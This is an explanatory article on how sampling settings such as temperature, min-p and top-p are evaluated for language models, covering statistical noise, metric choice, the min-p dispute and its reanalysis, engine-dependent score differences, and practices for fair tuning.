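The top score in a small test can be due to chance, and it may not hold at another temperature. In part of the coding-agent experiment by Roush and colleagues, agents with longer time limits than in the main test tried to resolve 50 GitHub issues under each of six sampling rules. At temperature 1, the Top-H agent came first with 56%, while the others resolved between 46% and 52%. With 50 issues the standard error is about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a lead of this size. At temperature 1.5, the Top-H agent resolved only 18%, while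 the min-p, top-nσ and P-less agents resolved between 48% and 58%.

### How the metric picks the winner

Even without any sampling error, the choice of metric can decide which setting wins. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Outputs that break the rule | Outputs with a nonword | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Setting B | 1% | 9% | 10% |

Someone who adds the two rates would choose A, while someone who counts only violations would choose B. In general, B is the better choice if a violation matters more than 1.4 times as much as a nonword. A company with a legal reason to avoid a word might well give violations that much weight, but a publisher of children's books might not.

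A strong repetition penalty could produce a result like B's. If the penalty counts words in the prompt, it can suppress forbidden words that appear there even when the model isn't following the instruction. A test that measured only compliance would then give the penalty a better score without detecting the nonwords.

Combining the two rates also hides the trade-off between them. If each setting produced 200 outputs, A would have 12 violations and 4 outputs with nonwords, while B would have 2 and 18. Each difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But the combined totals, 16 and 20, are close enough that the difference could be chance.

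The best setting also depends on how many attempts a test allows. Coding and mathematics tests often use pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − P)^K. Suppose greedy decoding always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, while each attempt at a higher temperature has a 70% chance on the first group and a 10% chance on the second. Greedy decoding scores higher with one attempt, 60% to 46%, but the higher temperature scores higher with ten, 86% to 60%.

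Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this effect with four models on coding, mathematics and reasoning about what other people believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak, sometimes at temperature zero. The best mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Much of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit each value of K.

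This also applies to rules about words. A program can check for a forbidden word, so a user could generate ten outputs and keep one that complies. The best temperature for that user may be higher than for someone who has to use the first output. A published score is a poor guide if it was measured with a different number of attempts than the user will make.

### The dispute over min-p

One argument about these problems concerns min-p. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported that min-p improved the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Their evidence included benchmarks, human ratings, comparisons by a language model, and a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p.

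The benchmark differences were largest at high temperatures. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
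| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At temperatures 2 and 3, min-p apparently kept the output readable enough to contain an answer, but the answers were about as good as guesses. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than any score in the table. Min-p's advantage at high temperature is real, and it fits La Rosa's later finding that truncation helps mainly when high temperature has already damaged the output. But someone who only wanted correct answers would have no reason to use those temperatures.

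#### The 2025 reanalysis

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined all four kinds of evidence in the original min-p paper, starting with people's ratings of stories for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 10. The original paper compared only min-p and top-p. Participants had also rated stories from sampling without truncation, but the paper left out those scores, which were a third of all the ratings collected.

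Nguyen and colleagues wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p across all settings. They based this on a single statistical test that pooled every setting. In half of the settings, top-p was 0.1, which often leaves only one token. The resulting stories were very similar, and at temperature 1 they scored 2.4 for diversity, against 5.8 for min-p. Including such a low value would reduce top-p's average even if top-p did as well as min-p at a normal value.

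Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the other half, comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling at three temperatures. Five of the 12 were significant at the usual 5% level. But running 12 independent tests at that level gives a 46% chance of at least one false positive, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The only difference that remained significant was that min-p's stories scored higher for quality than those from plain sampling at temperature 3.

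Min-p may still have an advantage. Its average was higher in all 12 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction can easily miss small effects. However, all the participants read the same three stories for each setting, so their dozens of ratings, though good evidence about those stories, are weak evidence about what the sampling rule would produce next time.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for the comparisons judged by a language model, the original team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. The judge's win rates had a standard error of about 1.9 points. If all settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 20 would still beat the best of 10 by 0.6 points on average, and the best of 2 by 2.5 points. At temperature 1, the original paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01%)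 and the lower of two for top-p (50.07%). With the lower min-p score and the higher top-p score, top-p would have led by 0.3 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues then compared the rules on GSM8K, giving each the same number of tries. They ran 9 models, each with and without instruction training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. At every temperature, they tested top-k, top-p and min-p at six strengths each, and they averaged each result over three seeds. They then drew equal numbers of settings at random for each rule, from 1 to 100, and recorded the best score in each draw. This method still inflates every rule's best score, but by roughly the same amount, so the comparison is fairer.

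Min-p had no consistent advantage. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference on 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better on the other three. The original team objected that the prompts used the wrong format for most of the models. With the standard format, min-p did better on two Gemma models, but the overall result was nearly the same.

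The two papers address partly different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the rules with each at its best temperature, which was low for many models, and at low temperatures the rules hardly differ. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules at the same temperature, because users often pick a temperature first. A user who wants a temperature of 2 could therefore benefit from min-p even though it doesn't raise the best achievable score. The equal-budget test also covered only one benchmark and models with at most 9 billion parameters.

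#### What the original authors changed

In a revised version, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and withdrew the figure of 54,000 repositories, which came from a text search with many false positives. They now cite the popularity of the programs that offer min-p, which still doesn't show how many people use it. They also published more of their comparisons judged by a language model. The highest win rate was 56.54%, for min-p at temperature 1.5. A second run with the same settings but a different seed scored 52.86%. The drop could be chance, but we would also expect it after picking the highest of the table's 39 entries.

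The team also ran a second study with human readers, using complete stories and more usual values of top-p. These are the average quality scores out of 10:

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2–7.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.0–1.3 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Min-p clearly held up better as the temperature rose, although each score comes from a single story. It didn't produce better stories at high temperatures than at 1. The revised paper's table lists a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2, the highest of any setting, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the published data. With that correction, the highest diversity score is 7.10, for min-p 0.1 at temperature 2, barely above its 6.97 at temperature 1.

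The order in which temperature and truncation were applied probably doesn't explain the weaker results of the first study. Nguyen and colleagues attribute those results to Hugging Face's library applying temperature after truncation, but Roush and colleagues, a group that includes three of the min-p authors, report that the library applies temperature first by default. The order also can't explain why plain sampling, which has no truncation, scored nearly 8 for quality at temperature 2 in the first study and about 1 in the second. A default such as the library's top-k of 50 may still have been active in the first study. The first group of readers may also have been less careful, as they gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage that includes "water cascader down massive cavern".

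Schaeffer objects that the team made major changes after peer review ended, some unannounced, and considers their public comment on the changes misleading and incomplete.

The latest paper from the min-p side, by Roush and colleagues in November 2026, finds that most rules perform about the same at temperature 1. This is consistent with the reanalysis, which the paper does not cite. The paper also supports the narrower claim that min-p holds up much better than top-p at higher temperatures. The original claim that min-p is better at any temperature no longer has much support.

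### Seeds, hardware and software

A score can also change when the settings stay the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics. One of their tests was AIME 2024, a 30-question competition in which one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The table lists the largest variation they report from each source.

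| What changed | Largest variation in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing hardware | 8 points |

The differences between temperature and top-p settings are more meaningful than the differences between seeds, because each setting's score is an average over several seeds. Higher temperatures tended to give better accuracy but less stable scores. A user who tuned the temperature with one run per setting could not have told whether a higher score came from the temperature or from random variation between runs.

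Some published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. The Open-RS developers had reported that extra training raised their three models' scores by 10 to 15 points. Over ten random seeds, the three models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. The standard deviation between seeds was about 5 to 8 points.

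Scores vary less on larger tests. *LongR* (2026) reports scores of 35.8%, 36.2% and 37.8% for one model with three seeds on LongBench v2, which has 503 questions. The standard deviation was 1.0 point, about half of what the formula for independent errors predicts. We would expect roughly this when every run uses the same questions, although three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

Changing seeds doesn't reveal errors that come from the software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five inference engines and in Hugging Face's library as a reference. They used greedy decoding, the same hardware and the same weights, and averaged over twelve seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference library and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The standard deviation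 across seeds was zero in most cases, so someone who used only one engine would have thought the score was exact.

Ollama accounts for much of the largest gap between engines. Without Ollama, the same model's scores ranged from 73.5% to 78.5%, and for many other combinations of model and test the engines differed by less than 4 points. The models ranked in the same order as in the reference for 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. Changing the engine is therefore unlikely to make a weak model outscore a much stronger one, but it can easily reverse a close comparison between two settings.

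Pape and colleagues traced the differences to two causes. First, engines process logits differently by default. Temperature and truncation can't change which token ranks first, so a default repetition penalty is one of the few sampling settings that could affect greedy decoding. Second, engines add numbers in different orders to save time, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the logits. If two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

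These differences also affect measurements of reasoning length. On GPQA, the DeepSeek-trained model's outputs were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in the reference library. No temperature or penalty setting tested on Qwen3-8B changed the length by nearly as much. Comparing reasoning length between two settings is therefore unreliable if they ran in different engines.

Even a change inside one engine can alter the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching only the component that computes attention, a central step in these models, changed the output for 39% to 55% of prompts. Many of those changes may not affect the score, but readers often can't check because papers rarely give enough detail. Among studies that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

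### Safeguards for tuning

The most effective safeguard is to keep the test items separate from the items used for tuning. With 400 items, a user could compare 20 settings on the first 200, choose one, and run only that setting on the other 200. The second score still has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the user dislikes that score and goes back to try more settings, the second 200 items become part of the tuning and no longer provide this safeguard.

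The tuning set doesn't have to match the test set perfectly. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@K depended more on the number of attempts than on how hard the individual questions were. A somewhat easier tuning set may therefore lead to a good choice, if both sets use the same number of attempts. They did not test word constraints, so the tuning set should still include every kind of rule that matters, such as required and forbidden words.

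Methods being compared also need equal tuning. Each one, including the simple baseline, should get the same number of settings, the same range of temperatures and the same number of seeds. Plain sampling may have fewer useful settings to try because it has only a temperature to tune. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the best score against the number of settings tried, which shows how much of a lead comes from extra searching.

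Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting the average and standard deviation. Suppose someone compares 11 equally good temperatures on AIME 2024, and the standard deviation between seeds is 4.8 points, as it was for one of the models they tested. With one seed per temperature, the best score would be about 7.6 points too high on average. With ten seeds, the error would fall to about 2.4 points, which is still large enough to matter, so running more seeds doesn't replace testing on separate items.

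Ten answers to each of 30 questions also can't be treated as answers to 300 separate questions, so La Rosa estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together. He also calculated an upper limit for the largest gain among all the comparisons, because the largest of many results is partly luck. Before testing four of the models, he fixed how large a drop in accuracy would count as a collapse, so he could not adjust the definition to fit their results.

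A useful report lists all the settings tried, not only the best-scoring one, and gives separate results for rule violations, nonwords, false statements and output length. Roush and colleagues recommend publishing the full sampling configuration, the order in which its steps run, and the number of tokens that remain after each step. The engine and its version, the length limit, and whether penalties count tokens in the prompt can matter just as much.

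Measuring rare errors takes large samples. If 200 outputs contain no nonwords, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, because a setting with that rate would produce 200 clean outputs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean outputs.

The chosen setting should be tested with the same engine, prompts, temperature and length limit that people will use. A result at temperature 2 is little help to someone who will run the model at 0.7, and a score from vLLM may not hold in Ollama. The test is worth repeating after a change of model, especially if the settings include a repetition penalty.
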